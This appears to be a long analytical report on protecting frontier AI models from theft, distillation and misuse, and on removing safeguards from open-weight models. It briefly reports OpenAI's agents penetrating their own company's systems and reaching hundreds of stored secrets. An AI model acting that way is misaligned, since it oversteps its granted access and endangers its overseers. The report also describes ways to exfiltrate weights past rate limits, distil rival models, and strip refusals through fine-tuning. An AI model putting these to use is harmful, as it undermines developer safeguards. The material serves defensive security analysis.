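The experts disagreed more about these upper levels than about anything else in the benchmarks. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including the leading states. Others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, companies can protect their models from everyone without giving up much. If the second group is right, the leading states will get any model they want badly enough, but SL4 is still worth having because it should stop most ordinary operations, which are far more numerous.

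The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

### Limits on how fast data can leave

One disputed measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model. A leading model's weights take up terabytes (trillions of bytes), while a text answer takes up a few thousand bytes, so such a limit might let answers through but make theft very slow.

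The time it takes to steal a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 100 million seconds, or about three years. By then the model would be old, and the company would have had much longer to detect the theft.

A company with a popular model has to apply such a limit separately to each machine or small group of machines, because a limit on the whole service would be either too low to serve customers or too high to protect the weights. A token of English text takes up about four and a half bytes, so 10 kilobytes per second is about 2,200 tokens per second, enough for about 44 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. A service with 100,000 simultaneous users would send out more than 22 megabytes per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte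 in about half a day.

A thief could then try to take a different part of the file from each machine. A thousand machines, each limited to 10 kilobytes per second, would let out a terabyte in about 28 hours. The thief could also shrink the file first by storing each number with a quarter of the original precision. This would lose some quality but cut the time needed on a single machine from three years to about nine and a half months. Developers also have to copy weights at full speed when they open a new data centre, so the limit needs an exception, which a thief could try to exploit.

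The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. The arithmetic supports the first group when an intruder controls a few machines, and the second when the intruder controls the system that manages all of them. Output limits make most sense alongside monitoring, because slowing a theft gives a company more time to respond only if somebody is watching. They don't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

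### Weights that have already leaked

RAND's study cites two irreversible leaks of models that were arguably among the best of their day. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak required hacking the developer. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Giving copies to vetted outsiders may be the easiest way to lose control of a model, because the weights are then only as safe as the least careful recipient keeps them.

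Since then, nobody appears to have publicly reported that a criminal group or an intelligence agency has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is some evidence that criminals have not done so, because they might well have tried to sell the weights or demand a ransom. It is very weak evidence that states have not, because their operations stay hidden for so long.

Companies now also have to consider their own AI agents as possible intruders. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys. An AI agent working inside a company resembles an employee with a login, and SL3 is the first level designed to stop such an employee.

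### Where developers stood in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a level on its own scale, with protections it described as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The measures it had planned for this level resemble RAND's SL3. They include temporary access to weights, granted only with more than one person's approval, and fake weights to bait intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

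But ASL-3 covers less than OC3 does. In the month of the release, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, instead of only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. RAND counts insiders in OC3, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Two years after RAND's study, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises protection at the level of ASL-3 or better. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if one company paused to add protections and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections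 would set the pace.

This reasoning applies to theft too. A state that wants a leading model can steal from the least protected of several companies with similar models, so one company's investment in SL4 protects much less than an industry-wide standard would. The recommendation also has a gap. At the research threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft won't help even attackers backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe, but SL4, as RAND defines it, stops most of those states' standard operations and not the handful they care about most. Anthropic has launched ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also suggests a political remedy, a credible safety regime that would bind governments and companies so that they need not treat one another as threats to their weights.

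Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the people most likely to misuse a model rarely have the skill to steal it, which is a reason for weaker protection against theft. The argument holds for someone who steals a model to use it, but not for a skilled group that steals the weights and then sells or publishes them. Google has since raised its standard of protection.

Outsiders can do little more than guess how well these defences work. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, and that a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4. Thiergart stressed that none of this was public.

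If the estimate is still about right, opportunistic hackers will usually fail and criminal syndicates will often fail, but a standard operation by a capable intelligence agency has a good chance of succeeding. More countries than the leading three or so have such an agency. In the worked example, *a* for the 20 "other states" was 0.3. If it were 0.9, publication would give the model to 2 more of them instead of 14. Where harm rises steeply with resources, the harm added by publication would fall from 50,750 units to 38,750. The figures for criminals and individuals would not change.

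The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to develop an SL5 standard that companies could meet while staying productive and competitive. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. A company that may need an isolated data centre in 2028 therefore has to decide whether to build one before it knows how dangerous its models will be.

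Even smaller improvements take time away from training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said the company wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He denied that any incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

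Anthropic accepted a costly delay, which is evidence that it did not consider its existing security good enough for its next model. The delay also fits the company's wider strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A lead over those states is worth little if they can copy the weights.

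### Whether AI lifts weaker attackers into higher classes

RAND wrote its class definitions when hacking into a well-defended company took skilled people. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, published results that put this assumption in doubt. It had tested models on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for practising attacks. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had modelled likely threats, had the network's security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in.

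The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It was only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the median cost was $168.

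The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network, whereas a real AI company employs people to look for intruders. Customers using the public version would face the safeguards, but switching them off is realistic for thieves, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without them.

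The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

In RAND's classes, an OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. At the median price in the British test, an amateur with OC1's $1,000 could pay for about six attempts, and an OC2 hacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60. With such a model and no restrictions on its use, a lone attacker may be able to do some of an OC3 team's work, especially finding software flaws and moving through a network after getting in.

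Attackers in classes OC4 and OC5 have resources that AI doesn't supply: people who can bribe an engineer, intercept a delivery of equipment or enter a building, legal protection at home, and access built up over many years. A model could write a convincing letter to the engineer, but someone still has to find the money and take the risk. AI therefore does much more to weaken the case for relying on SL2 or a partly finished SL3 than to erase the difference between a gang and a state. Zero-days may be an exception. A large supply of them used to distinguish the best-resourced attackers, but it will do so less if models can find them cheaply.

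Effects outside the laboratory have been less dramatic so far. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, still expected attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. By late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

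These reports came before the Zero Energy results, in response to which the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). They also concern attacks on organisations in general, many of which neglect basic security. An AI company with good security should be harder to steal from with these attacks, and it can use its own models to search for flaws before outsiders have equally capable models.

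A moderate rise in the number of criminal groups that steal the model could matter a great deal, because any of them might publish it. In the worked example, 2% of 1,000 groups, or 20, get the model despite restriction. If AI raised that to 20%, 200 groups would have it. Publication would still give it to 400 more. But if each of the 200 had an independent 1% chance of publishing the model, the chance that at least one did would be 87%, up from 18% with 20 groups. Security against criminals therefore has to keep the number of thieves very small.

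### Protecting the know-how behind the weights

A state that can't steal a finished model may try to steal the knowledge needed to make one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They found 44 attack routes, again in nine categories, and proposed five security levels to match the attacker classes.

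Insights are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. With outgoing data limited to 10 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take three years to steal, but a page of text would take less than a second. An employee who changes jobs takes the knowledge with them without copying anything.

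The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that each employee learns only what the job requires and as few people and systems as possible have access to all the information. The two lowest security levels mostly extend normal business security. The third adds measures against insiders and a formal system for classifying information. Stopping capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Such rules would hamper research that depends on people exchanging ideas, and some would need government support. RAND still considers the problem "not intractable", because companies can substantially reduce the risk with practical steps.

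Criminal gangs can't afford to train a large model, so stolen training methods mainly help states. These methods stay useful after the stolen weights of any one model are outdated. A developer defending against criminals can therefore concentrate on protecting its weights, but to keep its lead over a rival state, it also has to protect its training methods, which is harder.

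## Getting round a closed model through its hosted service

Keeping the weights private doesn't stop attackers who only need to use the model through its hosted service. Someone who wants help writing malware needs the model's answers, which anyone with an account can get. A company that wants to copy the model's abilities can collect many answers and train its own model on them. In both cases the requests pass through the provider's machines, which gives the provider several ways to interfere.

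### What a provider can do to a customer

A provider can turn people away when they sign up. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans the account if the holder doesn't provide it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

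The provider can also filter requests and answers with classifiers, programs trained to recognise dangerous content. These work best when the dangerous material is easy to define. Anthropic built its biological classifier to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could kill on a large scale. In two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through because the same methods can produce painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't block the harmful uses of such work while allowing the beneficial ones, because it can't reliably detect the user's intent.

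Monitoring many requests together can reveal misuse that no single request shows. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and they talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and the fraud was visible only when the operation was viewed as a whole.

The provider can then ban the accounts. A ban achieves little if the attacker has more accounts, so Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all together.

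The developer can also change the safeguards on a model already in service. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, that let the model search for software flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the model went offline three days after its release, following a government directive, and returned on 1 July with a new system to detect and block jailbreaks.

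### Limiting a model to approved users

The strictest form of hosted access is limited to vetted customers. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, these customers use the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it reserved Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards, for trusted organisations.

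OpenAI used vetting to limit early access. On 26 June 2026, it previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" and delayed a wider release at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not want it to become the default. Such a preview gives testers and defenders a head start but keeps others out only briefly, whereas Anthropic's arrangement can keep the riskiest functions from the public for as long as the company chooses.

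Vetting seems to have worked so far. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and no attempts to copy Mythos through its answers. But a Russian-speaking extortionist broke into an AI company's testing system, took its access keys, and then attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

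The case shows that vetted access has a weakness, because each approved organisation gives attackers another place to break in. But a thief who steals a customer's login can use the model only until the provider notices and cancels the login. Meta could not cut off access this way once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

Anthropic now says that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It argues from the toxin research that if the text of a request can't show whether the work is legitimate, the provider has to know who sent it.

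### Recorded misuse by criminals and states

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks largely by itself. Lenz, a site that checks public claims, summarises press coverage in which Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group with high confidence and put the number of targets at about thirty. By September 2026 Anthropic was seeing the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Its report includes these cases:

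| Attacker | Use of Claude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, consistent with the one known as Midnight Blizzard | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Searched for passwords and keys, explored networks, extracted data | Took over a terabyte from one technology company, and data on about 200 client organisations from another |
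| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations; found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| One French-speaking political hacker | Wrote and tested an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for running websites | Broke into at least four websites; took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions |

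The French-speaking hacker had the staff of an OC1 or OC2 operation on RAND's scale. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

This sounds more alarming than the assessment by Britain's NCSC, which found in November that AI tools had given the typical attacker no new capability. The two are compatible, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The cases show what a skilled or persistent customer can achieve, but give little evidence of how often it happens.

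Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some, and the company's investigators found others. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to make tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Providers can count only the misuse they catch. If Anthropic caught half of the offending accounts, there were 1,664 in total, and if it caught a tenth, there were 8,320. Nothing in the data indicates which is closer. The sample probably also overrepresents careless attackers. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for instance, exposed a server's address and several of the keys used to run the operation. Attackers who chose an open-weight model to avoid being watched don't appear in the data.

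Detection often comes late, too. Anthropic says it "disrupted" every case in its report, but the French-speaking hacker's campaign ran for a month, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen AI account for about three weeks, by which time they had taken the data.

### How banned users return

Most of the evasion that Anthropic describes starts with someone else's account. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to the model, and use or sell them. The victim pays for the computing, and the attacker's requests are hidden among the victim's own. Resellers also open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to people the provider would refuse.

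Resale makes monitoring harder because one account may carry requests from many people. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but their presence shows that a ban on a whole country mainly keeps out people who choose to obey it.

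Some users also divide their work among several companies' models, so that no provider sees all of it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. This sharing helps only if enough of them take part.

So *a*, the share of attackers who get a restricted model anyway, may be higher for weak attackers than the chance of theft suggests. In the worked example, it was 2% for the 1,000 criminal groups, and publication gave the model to 580 more of them. If hosted access raised it to 30%, publication would add only 300. But that calculation treats a customer as equal to someone with the weights, even though the provider can still refuse the worst requests and cut the customer off in the middle of an attack. A fairer calculation would count each hosted attacker as a fraction of someone with the weights, and better safeguards would make that fraction smaller.

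### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller "student" on the answers of a stronger "teacher" to get a version that costs less to run. A company that copies a competitor's model in this way does roughly the following:

1. It gets access to the teacher, through many accounts if the provider would refuse it as a customer.
2. It prepares a large number of prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as programming.
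3. It saves the answers, together with the teacher's reasoning if it can obtain that.
4. It discards poor answers, sometimes by having the teacher grade them.
5. It trains the student until the student gives similar answers.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training makes the teacher's choice more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the usual measure of error is:

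Error = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The teacher's next token adds about 2.3 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the student gives it a probability of 0.9. Software adjusts the student's weights to lower the average across all the saved answers. Alternatively, the student can attempt tasks, the teacher can score the attempts, and the developer can reinforce those that score well.

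The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and the saved answers give it limited information about the teacher. Each answer is only one of many the teacher could have given, and the customer normally doesn't see how likely the others were. Providers can also reveal less. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version, although several laboratories found ways to recover some of the original.

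Distillation also tends not to copy safeguards. A provider's filters and account bans are outside the model, so a student model cannot learn them. It could learn the teacher's trained refusals, but a company that collects answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals to help with weapons.

Distillation also requires the ability to train a model. An attacker needs a capable student model, and the chips and engineers to improve it. Large AI companies can therefore do much more than criminal groups, which have little prospect of distilling a leading model themselves beyond fine-tuning an existing open-weight model on a modest set of the leading model's answers.

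### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges in total, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In September, Anthropic added larger campaigns and four more laboratories to its accusations.

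| Laboratory | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
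| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; bought records of other people's exchanges |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times February's total, even though some cover only a few weeks. The growth may partly reflect better detection.

Anthropic identified the February campaigns from network addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies that had seen the same users. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

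Volume alone would not have exposed all of these accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. But in one ten-day period Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day each, which is what an ordinary customer might send. To catch such accounts, a provider has to notice that thousands of apparently unrelated customers are doing the same thing.

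Many of Moonshot's requests were questions from users of its Kimi models. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded these questions to Claude, shown the users Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. Requests from real users are varied and look natural, which makes them good training material and hard to filter out.

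The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* identifies it as NSTM-4). The memorandum accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models (Associated Press, 2026). Toner (2026) testified to the Senate the same month that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this. By September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had named six companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

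### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Kratsios said the government had information that the company had distilled Fable to develop it (Acharya and Chiacu, Reuters, 2026). Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3.

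Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and reports that several AI researchers called the accusations political or reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval between the releases in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations were unsupported by evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

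The dates show that Moonshot did not build K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, but it could still have used them to a smaller extent. Fable had also been available for three days in June, and a developer can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, long after most of the work is done. Fifteen days would be tight even for this late addition, but not obviously impossible.

Anthropic's own report gives little support to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3. The campaigns that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus models, which were less capable than Fable, and most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The only laboratory Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American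 company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude, but it has not been proven that it distilled Fable.

### How much ability a copy acquires

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. The experiments also suggest that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention either, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by filtering dangerous topics.

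Anthropic competes with these laboratories and favours export controls on chips, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Chinese ministry has the opposite interest and credits years of basic research. Some researchers in Shen's article pointed to technical innovations in K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House memorandum condemns the practice but acknowledges that copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

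If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 23 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on many trillions, so the exchanges could not have supplied K3's general knowledge. But fine-tuning needs little data, so they could still have greatly affected how K3 reasons and carries out long tasks.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gains from distillation, which probably varies with the ability being copied, the design of the model being trained and the skill of the laboratory training it. The decisive test, which only Moonshot could run, would be to train K3 once with Claude's answers and once without them, then compare the results.

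Comparing the finished models gives weaker evidence of whether K3 was copied. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot's admission of "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An imperfect copy would show such a gap, but so would an independently developed model that was a few months behind. Users' impressions are even weaker evidence, because some people who thought they were using Kimi were reading Claude's answers.

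### From a copy to a public download

Distillation gives weaker attackers access to some of a closed model's abilities when an AI company copies those abilities into its own model and publishes the weights. A criminal group that could not have broken into the original developer or trained a student model can then download the copy. Anthropic warned of this in February and pointed out that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

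In the worked example where every holder does equal harm, publishing the original model adds 10,094 units of harm. If the developer restricts it but another company publishes a copy that gives each new holder half as much ability to do harm, 5,047 units are added anyway, so restriction prevents only half as much harm as it would have without the copy. In practice, the copy may remove either all of restriction's benefit against a given attack or none of it. A copy good enough to find flaws in hospital software is as useful for that purpose as the original, but if it falls just short of being able to design a pathogen, it doesn't add to that threat.

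Nobody has yet shown that a model limited to approved users has been copied in this way. The laboratories copied models that anyone could buy, and K3's abilities might have become public at nearly the same time without any copying. Still, the evidence suggests that a closed developer can detect copying more easily if it vets its customers. A provider with millions of customers has to find the distillers among them, but a campaign of several million exchanges would be very hard to hide among a few hundred known customers. Keeping a dangerous ability in a vetted programme therefore delays its copying as well as its misuse.

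## What developers can build into weights before publishing them

People can run published weights without using the developer's servers, so the developer can influence their use only through what it built into them beforehand. The weights include no way to check who is using the model, so it runs the same calculation on the same question whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist types it.

### How users remove safeguards

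Developers sometimes publish a model with a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filters are still worth publishing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect them to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies that build on the model a starting point. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Zhipu, which publishes its own models' weights.

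Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a user can't leave them out. But a model refuses because training made refusal the most probable answer to certain requests, and further training can make it improbable again. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

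Few attackers have OpenAI's equipment, but they don't need it to undo a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its customers may remove some refusals by accident.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that Hugging Face offers thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. These counts are weak evidence of how many people use the models for harm, since many users probably just want fewer needless refusals.

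Most attackers don't have to alter a model themselves, because one skilled team can remove its refusals and post the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, which limits who can make the altered copy. But that copy costs no more to run than the original.

Attackers hardly need to alter some models. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that attackers will have a version that never refuses.

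### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one form of tamper-resistant training, the developer rehearses attacks on its own model. Let *w* be the weights and *A*(*w*) the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. Training then looks for weights that make this quantity small:

*E*(*w*) + *λ* × the average of *H*(*A*(*w*)) over the rehearsed attacks

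*E* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *H* is its harmful ability, and *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. In each round, software simulates an attack, measures how much harmful ability the attack restores, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less. This is meant to make removing a safeguard take nearly as many resources as retraining the model.

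A related method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model the subject, so it must still have had the knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, that fewer than 100 examples could undo unlearning.

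The value of rehearsal also depends on which attacks the developer includes. Existing safeguards typically fail against some of the changes a user can make to weights, and Tse and colleagues warn that developers' tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make this difficult. If removing a safeguard cost several thousand dollars, that would deter most amateurs in RAND's class OC1, but a criminal syndicate with a budget of $1 million could easily afford it and then share its altered copy.

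Two other ideas would let a developer publish a model and keep some control over it. Researchers have trained small models in which particular abilities occupy separate modules, so a developer could keep a dangerous module for vetted customers and publish the rest. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a chip will run them only with the developer's authorisation. Neither idea has worked yet at the scale of a leading model, and the second would defeat much of the purpose of publishing, because the developer would still decide who may use the model.

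### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't rely on refusals needs to know what its model could do after an attacker has trained it further. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is above RAND's ceiling for OC3 but within its ceiling for OC4. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. After training away the refusals, they trained one version to answer biology questions using web searches and another on 264 "capture-the-flag"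 challenges, exercises in which a competitor breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text.

The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In biology they also compared the model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, but did not run every rival on every test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four of the tests.

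| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how relevant to biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
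| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in 52 procedures that aren't online | Worse | Better |
| Four SecureBio tests | Virology and molecular biology | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Hacking exercises kept out of the training | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Attacks that take several steps | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

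Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web search. The published version scored zero on the Gryphon test because it always refused. The altered version scored above 20%, the researchers' rough estimate for a human expert. It still scored below the experts' 54% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

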